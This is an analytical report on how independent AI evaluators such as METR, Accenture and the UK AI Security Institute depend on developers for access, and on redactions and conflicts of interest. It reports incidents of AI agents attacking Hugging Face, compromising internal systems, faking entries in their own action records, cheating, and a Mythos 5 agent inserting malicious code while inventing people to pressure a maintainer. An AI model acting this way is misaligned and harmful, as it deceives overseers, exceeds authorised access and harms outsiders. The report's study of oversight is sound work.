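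After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR publicly called for independent investigations of serious incidents, as The Decoder reported. METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of such an investigation on 29 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began work at OpenAI's offices that evening. METR used about $400,000 in free credits.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what reasons the agents gave and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in its public call, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out other parts of METR's proposal, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation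 or its plans to prevent another attack. The agreement also excluded the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's models had been using in training since May, and the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

METR's access grew as it reported what was missing. The original plan allowed two days on site. METR started with about 80 transcripts and received another 200 during the visit, and the full set of message-board entries arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions. It then asked for broader data, but told OpenAI it would proceed without that data if the report described the gap. OpenAI initially chose to proceed without the broader data because assembling it would take longer, and invited METR back for two days to work with the data already available.

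In its second draft, METR warned that its transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and invited the investigators back for two more days. With the larger set, METR could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its data. METR learned only on this last visit that some agents had succeeded in faking entries in the records of their own actions. It found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments.

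The sequence is consistent with the model's prediction that developers withhold less when evaluators can disclose what they did not get, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence and for the main tool it used to analyze that evidence. It could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and blocked its own researchers from using it too. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask staff for data, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model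 made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. METR found that it made errors and adopted the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that it had deliberately given false answers.

Some critics objected to the investigators' personal ties. Curi reported in September that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but did not say whether he and OpenAI were already discussing a seat while it was under way. METR's policy of taking no money from developers does not cover family ties. There is no evidence that the marriage changed a finding. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, so a rule against every such tie could exclude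 many of the people able to do the work.

### Edits, redactions and softened findings

METR's agreement let it describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model. It commented on the drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR published the report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which METR had not seen in advance.

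METR was unusually open about how its relationship with OpenAI affected this process. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR said it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

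METR reported feeling pressure from the prospect of future access. It documented an effect on its wording and on the evidence it published, but no sign that its conclusions were weakened. Similarly, Sato, who worked on METR's GPT-5 evaluation, wrote that METR had redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions.

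METR has also published findings that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. It released its report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed it. The Hugging Face report stated that agents often knew they were breaking the rules and that none tried to alert a human. These examples are evidence against the idea that OpenAI blocks all bad news, but they are less informative about findings that are open to interpretation. Others may later see the record that cheating leaves, but only METR and OpenAI can compare the drafts and judge whether a change of emphasis made a problem seem smaller. METR's admission fits the model's prediction that pressure would show first in wording.

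In the model, an evaluator fears losing its own access to a client, but METR also feared that companies would stop inviting any independent researchers. A commitment to safety can thus make an evaluator more cautious in its wording.

### The developers' case for control

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, supports outside assessment as a complement to a developer's own work and gives several reasons for developers to control access.

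Security is one reason to limit evaluators' access. A detailed description of a model's safeguards could help attackers get around them, and a stolen model could not be recalled. The Forum therefore recommends that evaluators receive only the information they need, and that they first show they can protect it. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that even grey-box access can let an evaluator work out details of a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

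The Forum also has doubts about the competence of outside evaluators, writing that their methods vary in quality, qualified experts are scarce and the field lacks technical standards. A poor test can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test an agent that can work alone for hours.

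These are good reasons to screen evaluators and restrict how they handle information, but weaker reasons to let the developer alone decide when a test starts, how long it lasts and which questions it covers. The Forum describes developers as engaging outsiders when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to yield useful results, which leaves those decisions to the company being tested.

Many of the security risks have partial solutions. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, supervised document rooms, and software that lets evaluators study a model's internal data without obtaining a copy of the model. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) matched types of access with their security risks and proposed controls, in a project that Google supported. Such measures take staff time, but they would allow deeper access with less risk. Security concerns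 also don't justify a developer's influence over the tone of a report, because a reviewer could remove a password or a training method without commenting on how alarming the findings sound.

### What AEF-1 asks for

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum conditions among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, released the AEF-1 standard at its launch. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has explained how it applies each of the standard's five headings.

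| AEF-1 heading | SecureBio's practice | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for versions without safeguards, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate | Makes narrowed access visible, which may lower *d* |
| Conflicts of interest | Refuses payment that depends on results, and discloses funding and other conflicts | Stops fees from varying with the findings, and shows readers part of *v* |
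| Analytic autonomy | Controls its methods, analysis and public report | Preserves the choice between reporting and hiding |
| Transparent methods | Publishes the tests, settings, model versions and length of access | Raises *p*, because others can check the work |
| Sensitive information | Protects trade secrets, but lets no developer redact unfavourable results | Raises *p*, because readers learn if redactions affect the conclusions |

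Analytic autonomy matters most where a developer must approve publication. Under the model's assumptions, an evaluator can report a problem if it is willing to bear the cost. A developer with a veto can block the report even if the evaluator is willing, however large the evaluator's outside stake.

SecureBio's rule on redaction is hard to reconcile with the approval clause that OpenAI published, yet SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and has published its own report on GPT-5.5. SecureBio may have negotiated different terms, or OpenAI may have chosen not to use its full power under the clause. OpenAI could still use that power against the next unfavourable report unless SecureBio's contract removes it. AEF-1 is a commitment by evaluators, so it binds a developer only if its terms also appear in the contract.

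METR's Hugging Face report met some of these conditions. METR described its access, listed what was out of scope and stated whether the redactions mattered. But it needed OpenAI's agreement to publish most of this information.

None of the five headings obliges a developer to invite an evaluator back. This gap is important because *d* influences evaluators through their fear of losing future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends that access programmes run for several years and put their duration and renewal terms in writing. In the example with four equal clients, doubling *p* made reporting worthwhile only if *d* also halved. A standard like AEF-1 might double *p*, and a multi-year contract might halve *d*. The contract would have to guarantee the quality of access as well as its duration. Otherwise, a developer could promise three years of access but give the evaluator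 only five days and a low usage limit each time.

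## Evaluators inside Anthropic: METR unpaid, Accenture paid

In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to let two outside evaluators work inside the company. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, while Accenture, a global consulting firm, is paid by Anthropic. Both need Anthropic's permission to be there, so comparing them could help separate the effect of fees from the effect of access.

### The commitment and the accord

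Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amodei's greatest worry was AI systems doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and that he urged developers to slow down. A developer that promises to slow down has a reason to cheat, because its rivals might overtake it, so outsiders need a way to check that it keeps its promise.

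Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies.

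Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Going by that description, a developer might keep its pledge by paying a firm to test each new model from outside for a few days. Amodei's commitment is more demanding because it requires access that continues between releases and extends to the company's daily work.

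Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September and announced METR's access on 15 October. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations.

Embedding evaluators could solve a problem METR had at OpenAI, where its investigators had to ask staff for data because they could not search the company's systems themselves. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Such evaluators may already know that a record exists, which would make it harder for a developer to withhold it.

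### METR's terms

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. If all six belong to METR's technical staff, who numbered at least 25 in November, work at Anthropic occupies up to a quarter of that staff, well above the 10% or 15% benchmarks that other professions apply to fees. METR's dependence on Anthropic would not appear in its accounts because Anthropic pays it no fee.

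Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). This improves substantially on the contract terms OpenAI published, under which an evaluator needs written approval for its text.

Anthropic can redact what its evaluators publish. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) described the exceptions to free publication as limited to sensitive information. The terms for METR's first large study inside the company were broader and let Anthropic redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR began the study two months before Anthropic announced the embedded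 team, so the team's terms may be narrower.

Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's public commitment should make an open expulsion less likely, because it would be embarrassing. The commitment gives METR less protection against quieter measures, such as slower answers or fewer permissions on an internal system, because outsiders would not notice them unless METR told them.

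### What METR told the public

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress can accelerate and leave less time to find and fix dangers. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

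METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence in the public report was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

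On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had read both the public and private versions of the risk report, and Brinsa describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

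A reader of the public version could not have found this out. METR reported it while six of its employees worked in Anthropic's offices, which is good evidence that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings about a company that hosts it. The finding about acceleration was probably less unwelcome, because Amodei had already warned about it in September. The comments on the threshold and on Anthropic's wording are stronger evidence, because they concern the company's candour about its own safety policy.

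METR had also criticised Anthropic before receiving this access. METR (2026) wrote in May that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Three months later, METR's staff were working inside Anthropic with more access than before.

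The model's *d*, the probability that an evaluator loses its client by reporting a problem, looks low at Anthropic so far. Other companies may be less tolerant, and Anthropic could become so if a finding threatened a launch rather than only affecting the text of a risk report.

### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Anthropic let METR share METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

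The redactions affected central parts of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers could learn that METR saw no such bottleneck, but not its reasoning. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

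Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how it trains its models could help competitors move faster, which would defeat the purpose of Amodei's essay. But the redactions also make METR's judgement hard to check. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it, which makes it soft information in the sense used earlier. If METR had chosen a milder interpretation to stay on good terms with its host, hardly anyone outside the two organisations could tell.

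A METR employee had raised a similar concern before the report came out. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra also doubted that the field was ready for "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

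After the report, according to Mowshowitz, Cotra read METR's public findings alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's review had called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold in July. The difference suggests that these judgments depend heavily on interpretation, even among people at the same evaluator.

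Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Alternatively, a government institute or another evaluator could read it in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusions. This would make hiding a problem riskier without revealing anything to competitors.

Amodei also wanted embedded evaluators to report incidents. According to Begeek, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is an example of a public inquiry into such a case. Neither METR's list of updates in late November nor its home page on 5 December showed a similar report about Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

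### What the billion covers

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in what Anthropic calls "building capacity" for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will search for weaknesses in Anthropic's models, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards.

Accenture plans to spend its own billion, and none of it is income from Anthropic. Anthropic's billion might go to Accenture as payment for services, but it could also cover computing power, software, training or work by other evaluators.

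Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in the same announcement, Anthropic said the money for such work should come from a pool or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. Anthropic thus shares its critics' view of the fee, but it could reduce the problem in the meantime, for example by committing several years' payments in advance to an account that it cannot freeze after a bad report.

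If Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture in equal instalments of $200 million a year, it would supply about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Few auditors of any kind get a smaller share of their revenue from a client.

Like Andersen's Houston office, Faculty is a better unit to examine because its people do the work. The table shows how much yearly revenue, including Anthropic's payments, Faculty would need to stay within the benchmarks from other professions.

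| Anthropic's yearly payment to Faculty | Revenue needed to stay at 15% | Revenue needed to stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $1.33 billion | $2 billion |
| $50 million | $333 million | $500 million |
| $10 million | $67 million | $100 million |

Faculty would have to become a very large business to meet these benchmarks if most of the $1 billion goes to it, but a medium-sized consultancy could meet them if Anthropic paid it $10 million a year. The public figure of $1 billion is consistent with either case. Anthropic and Accenture could settle much of the question by publishing what Anthropic pays Faculty each year and what share of Faculty's revenue that is.

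Accenture's investment could also make it dependent on Anthropic. If it spends $200 million in a year on evaluators and tools, and could use three quarters of that for other developers, it would stand to lose the remaining $50 million if Anthropic ended the partnership. But BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reported that Accenture announced a similar commercial agreement with OpenAI in December 2025. The same evaluators might work for OpenAI, if OpenAI gave them access.

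The planned spending is also very large for this field. At about $460,000 per person per year, the rough labour cost derived earlier from AVERI's budget, $200 million would pay for more than 400 people, and the two companies' combined $400 million for more than 800. Brundage and colleagues put the whole specialised workforce at a few hundred in January 2026. Much of the money may go to computing power instead of salaries, but even half of it could create a workforce as large as the existing one. That would relieve the shortage of evaluators, but it would also tie a large part of the new supply to one developer and give METR and other nonprofits another wealthy competitor for staff.

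### An evaluator that also sells Claude

Accenture may have more at stake in its other business with Anthropic than in its evaluation fee. Under their December 2025 agreement, the two companies set up an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The companies also planned to sell a joint service to corporate technology heads and to develop products for banks, hospitals and governments.

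In the model, an auditor's stake is what it would lose without the client, which is closer to profit than to revenue. If Accenture kept 15% of a $200 million fee as profit, it would earn $30 million a year from the evaluation work. Its Claude consulting business would earn as much if each of the 30,000 trained staff brought in only $1,000 of extra profit a year. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the consulting business could easily be worth more to Accenture than the fee.

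A pooled fund or a government grant would therefore remove only part of Accenture's conflict of interest. Accenture could lose money by publishing a damaging report even if Anthropic did nothing in response. If Faculty found that Claude gave dangerous advice in hospitals, for example, Accenture's consultants would have trouble selling Claude to hospitals.

There are also reasons to expect Accenture to be candid. Its customers rely on its advice, and could leave or sue if it hid a flaw that later harmed them. It has far more money than METR to pay damages, and a far larger reputation to protect. It can also recommend OpenAI's products instead of Claude, and Anthropic would be reluctant to offend such a large customer. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. These points apply most to faults that business customers would notice, and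 much less to problems inside Anthropic, such as weak security or a crossed research threshold, which Accenture's customers might never hear about.

American rules for accountants allow an auditor to buy a client's ordinary products but not to go into business with the client. By analogy, Accenture's use of Claude Code might be acceptable, but selling a joint service with Anthropic would not be.

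Anthropic's own test is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily passes the financial part, though Faculty may not. Neither Accenture nor METR clearly passes the operational part. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers may rely on Claude Code, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR used free tokens from Anthropic to analyse the data for its study.

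### Can this pair isolate the effect of a fee?

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic at least twice, in May and in November. Accenture has had little time to build a record to compare with METR's. Even when it has one, the comparison will be hard to interpret, because the two organisations differ in size, purpose and commercial ties as well as in who pays them. If Accenture's reports turn out milder, the cause could be the fee, its Claude business or a different set of questions.

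Anthropic could run a fairer test by asking METR and Faculty to review the same section of its next risk report, using the same private data, and to write their conclusions before seeing each other's. It could also add a paid evaluator that sells no Claude services, to separate the effect of the fee from that of the consulting business. Clear differences in tone or substance would be informative, but agreement would be harder to interpret, since all the evaluators might be holding back to protect their access.

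The model predicts that unpaid evaluators will be about as cautious as paid ones when both depend on the developer for access and have nothing else at stake. METR has been blunt without being paid, which counts somewhat against this prediction. But METR has donors who might leave if it hid a problem, and staff who care about the risks, so the prediction does not quite apply to it.

### Guests and bank examiners

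Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Both sit among the employees, read internal documents and see decisions before the public does, but their legal positions are very different.

METR and Accenture are at Anthropic by invitation, and neither can order it to change anything. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a government agency with the legal power to demand records, question the bank's officers and order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. The bank cannot dismiss an examiner for asking too much.

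National banks in the United States pay for their own supervision through charges that the regulator sets. In the model, these charges do little damage because a bank can't withhold them to punish a critical examiner. The protection is imperfect, since a bank can sometimes switch regulators by changing its legal form, but the example still suggests that the power to withdraw money matters more than where the money comes from. By this reasoning, Anthropic could keep paying for evaluation without compromising it if someone else set the amount and chose the evaluator.

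Bank examiners have less freedom than METR to publish their findings, which they usually have to keep confidential. But their agency can act on a finding that the public never sees. METR can influence Anthropic only by persuading the company or informing others, so a redaction weakens METR's influence more than confidentiality weakens an examiner's.

Gyges considers the comparison so poor that proposing METR as a check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". Besides METR's lack of authority, Gyges objects to its small staff and its social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside too under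 similar rules.

Gyges is right about the lack of authority, and METR's staffing is thin for a job that includes checking training, security and compliance across a whole company. The November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, make it harder to fully accept the charge that METR isn't meaningfully independent. But they can't rule out that social ties influence which questions METR asks and how it answers them. Working side by side for months may also create new ties, which is why bank regulators rotate their examiners. METR could rotate its six people, but it has few others to send.

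Anthropic's case for the arrangement is more modest than Amodei's comparison with banking suggests. It says that it cannot publish some safety information because it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can examine this information on the public's behalf and report reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. On this view, METR has to tell legislators, customers and regulators enough for them to decide whether to act, but does not have to stop Anthropic from doing anything itself. The redactions therefore hinder METR's role more than its lack of legal powers does.

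Legal powers would not be enough on their own either, because a government inspector with full authority but no agreed test would still have to rely on judgement. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but embedded evaluators have no such rulebook. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

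### What OpenAI and Google have allowed

OpenAI has let outsiders in for shorter and narrower work. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring. Such a visit can reveal a great deal about one system, but the visitors leave before they can see whether the company fixes what they found.

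Google tried a different approach in August, before Amodei's essay. Brundage's institute AVERI, which does not normally carry out audits, tested Google's Gemini model in what the organisers called a double-blind audit. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the procedure. AVERI encrypted its questions, and Google encrypted the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system, after each side had approved the code that would run there. This prevented Google from seeing the questions and AVERI from copying the model. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

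This method weakens two common reasons for keeping evaluators out, the fear that they will leak a model and the fear that a developer will prepare for their questions. But it doesn't show evaluators how a company trains, protects or internally uses its models, which embedding is supposed to reveal. It also did little for the public in this case, because AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

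## The UK AI Security Institute and Claude Mythos 5.1

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, so developers cannot punish it by withholding fees, but it still needs them to share their models before release. On 4 August 2026, AISI published a damaging account of how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 behaved in one of its tests. Four weeks later, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first. The timing does not show why Anthropic did so, and the US government was restricting foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models that summer.

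### Cooperation before the July test

AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has relied on such companies' cooperation ever since. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public versions and internal security information. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its safeguards.

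In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. AISI published its own test results within six days, as Tech Policy Press noted. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version succeeded in six of ten and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. These results were alarming, but they supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, so AISI risked little by publishing them.

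### What Mythos 5 did in July

In late July AISI set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
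|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm.

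AISI also described its own mistakes. It did not monitor the test live, did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs worded the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. It planned an independent review by METR, which AISI partly funds.

AISI was candid in publishing this within a week, but the disclosure is a weak test of its independence because the agent had left its attempts publicly visible on GitHub, where the maintainer had already seen them. In the model's terms, *p* was high and the evidence was hard, so AISI would have taken a large risk by staying silent.

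According to Ticong, Anthropic accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed. It paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by another evaluation partner. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July, before AISI's report came out.

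### Anthropic withholds the next model

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was the first developer to keep a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic's announcement, which limited the model to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others, but it did not explain AISI's exclusion.

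AISI could still examine Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day, as an ordinary customer. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows. AISI therefore lost the chance to test the less restricted version and to find problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that AISI had no access to these either. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and says a British official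 confirmed the report. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request for the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series.

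AISI also kept publishing criticism. On 23 October, the same day Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI released a second study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reran the exercise with simulated targets and found that Mythos 5 often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

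The October study is better evidence about AISI's independence than the August report. Its findings depend on how researchers interpret a model's reasoning, so AISI could have softened them with little risk of exposure, and it had just seen how easily it could lose access.

### Why did AISI not get Mythos 5.1?

Neither side has given a full public explanation. The British government did not criticise Anthropic and said AISI continued to work closely with the company. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic declined to comment on the White House request.

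Anthropic's refusal may have been retaliation for the August report. The dates fit, but AISI had also published results on Mythos models in April and May, so a refusal at almost any point that summer would have followed some publication. Retaliation also seems less likely because Anthropic had just disclosed similar incidents itself and later gave METR, another critic, a team inside the company.

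American limits on sharing are the explanation with the most direct evidence. A senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI also regained access to a pre-release Mythos model after the White House reportedly changed course. But the press reported the request three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, and no public document shows that the request covered that model.

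Anthropic also had a security reason for caution. AISI's test had just let an agent attack strangers, and Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI (2026) writes that it has since done extensive work on security and monitoring. Security concerns fit the timing as well as retaliation does, because the same incident produced both those concerns and the critical report.

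Alternatively, AISI may have had too little time, since it was investigating an incident and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the day Mythos 5.1 came out. But a scheduling problem should have ended soon after launch, and AISI apparently still lacked access in late September.

Two comparisons give conflicting evidence about why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get it either. ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September and had not had time to publish anything critical about the models, so its exclusion suggests a wider limit on foreign access. But OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra before release, even though OpenAI rated that model's cybersecurity capability "critical". A uniform American rule should have prevented this, unless the US government had already finished reviewing Astra. AISI had also tested Mythos 5 while Anthropic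 restricted that model to selected American organisations.

The following evidence would separate the explanations better.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Retaliation | Messages linking the refusal to the August report, or worse access for AISI than for foreign evaluators that had published no criticism |
| American limits | A request covering Mythos 5.1, dated before 1 September |
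| Security concerns | A list of changes that Anthropic wanted from AISI, with access restored once AISI had made them |
| Timing | Records of a test that the two sides tried to schedule but could not fit in |

American limits seem the most likely main cause, but Anthropic's own motives could also have played a part. If the US government had to approve each foreign tester, Anthropic could choose how hard to argue for AISI. A company annoyed by a report might argue less hard, and outsiders would see only the American rule.

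Other evaluators have to estimate their own *d* from episodes like this one. An evaluator that thinks retaliation is possible may soften its next report even if Anthropic never retaliated. Anthropic could have easily reduced this effect by stating its reason when it launched the model.

### American power over the same models

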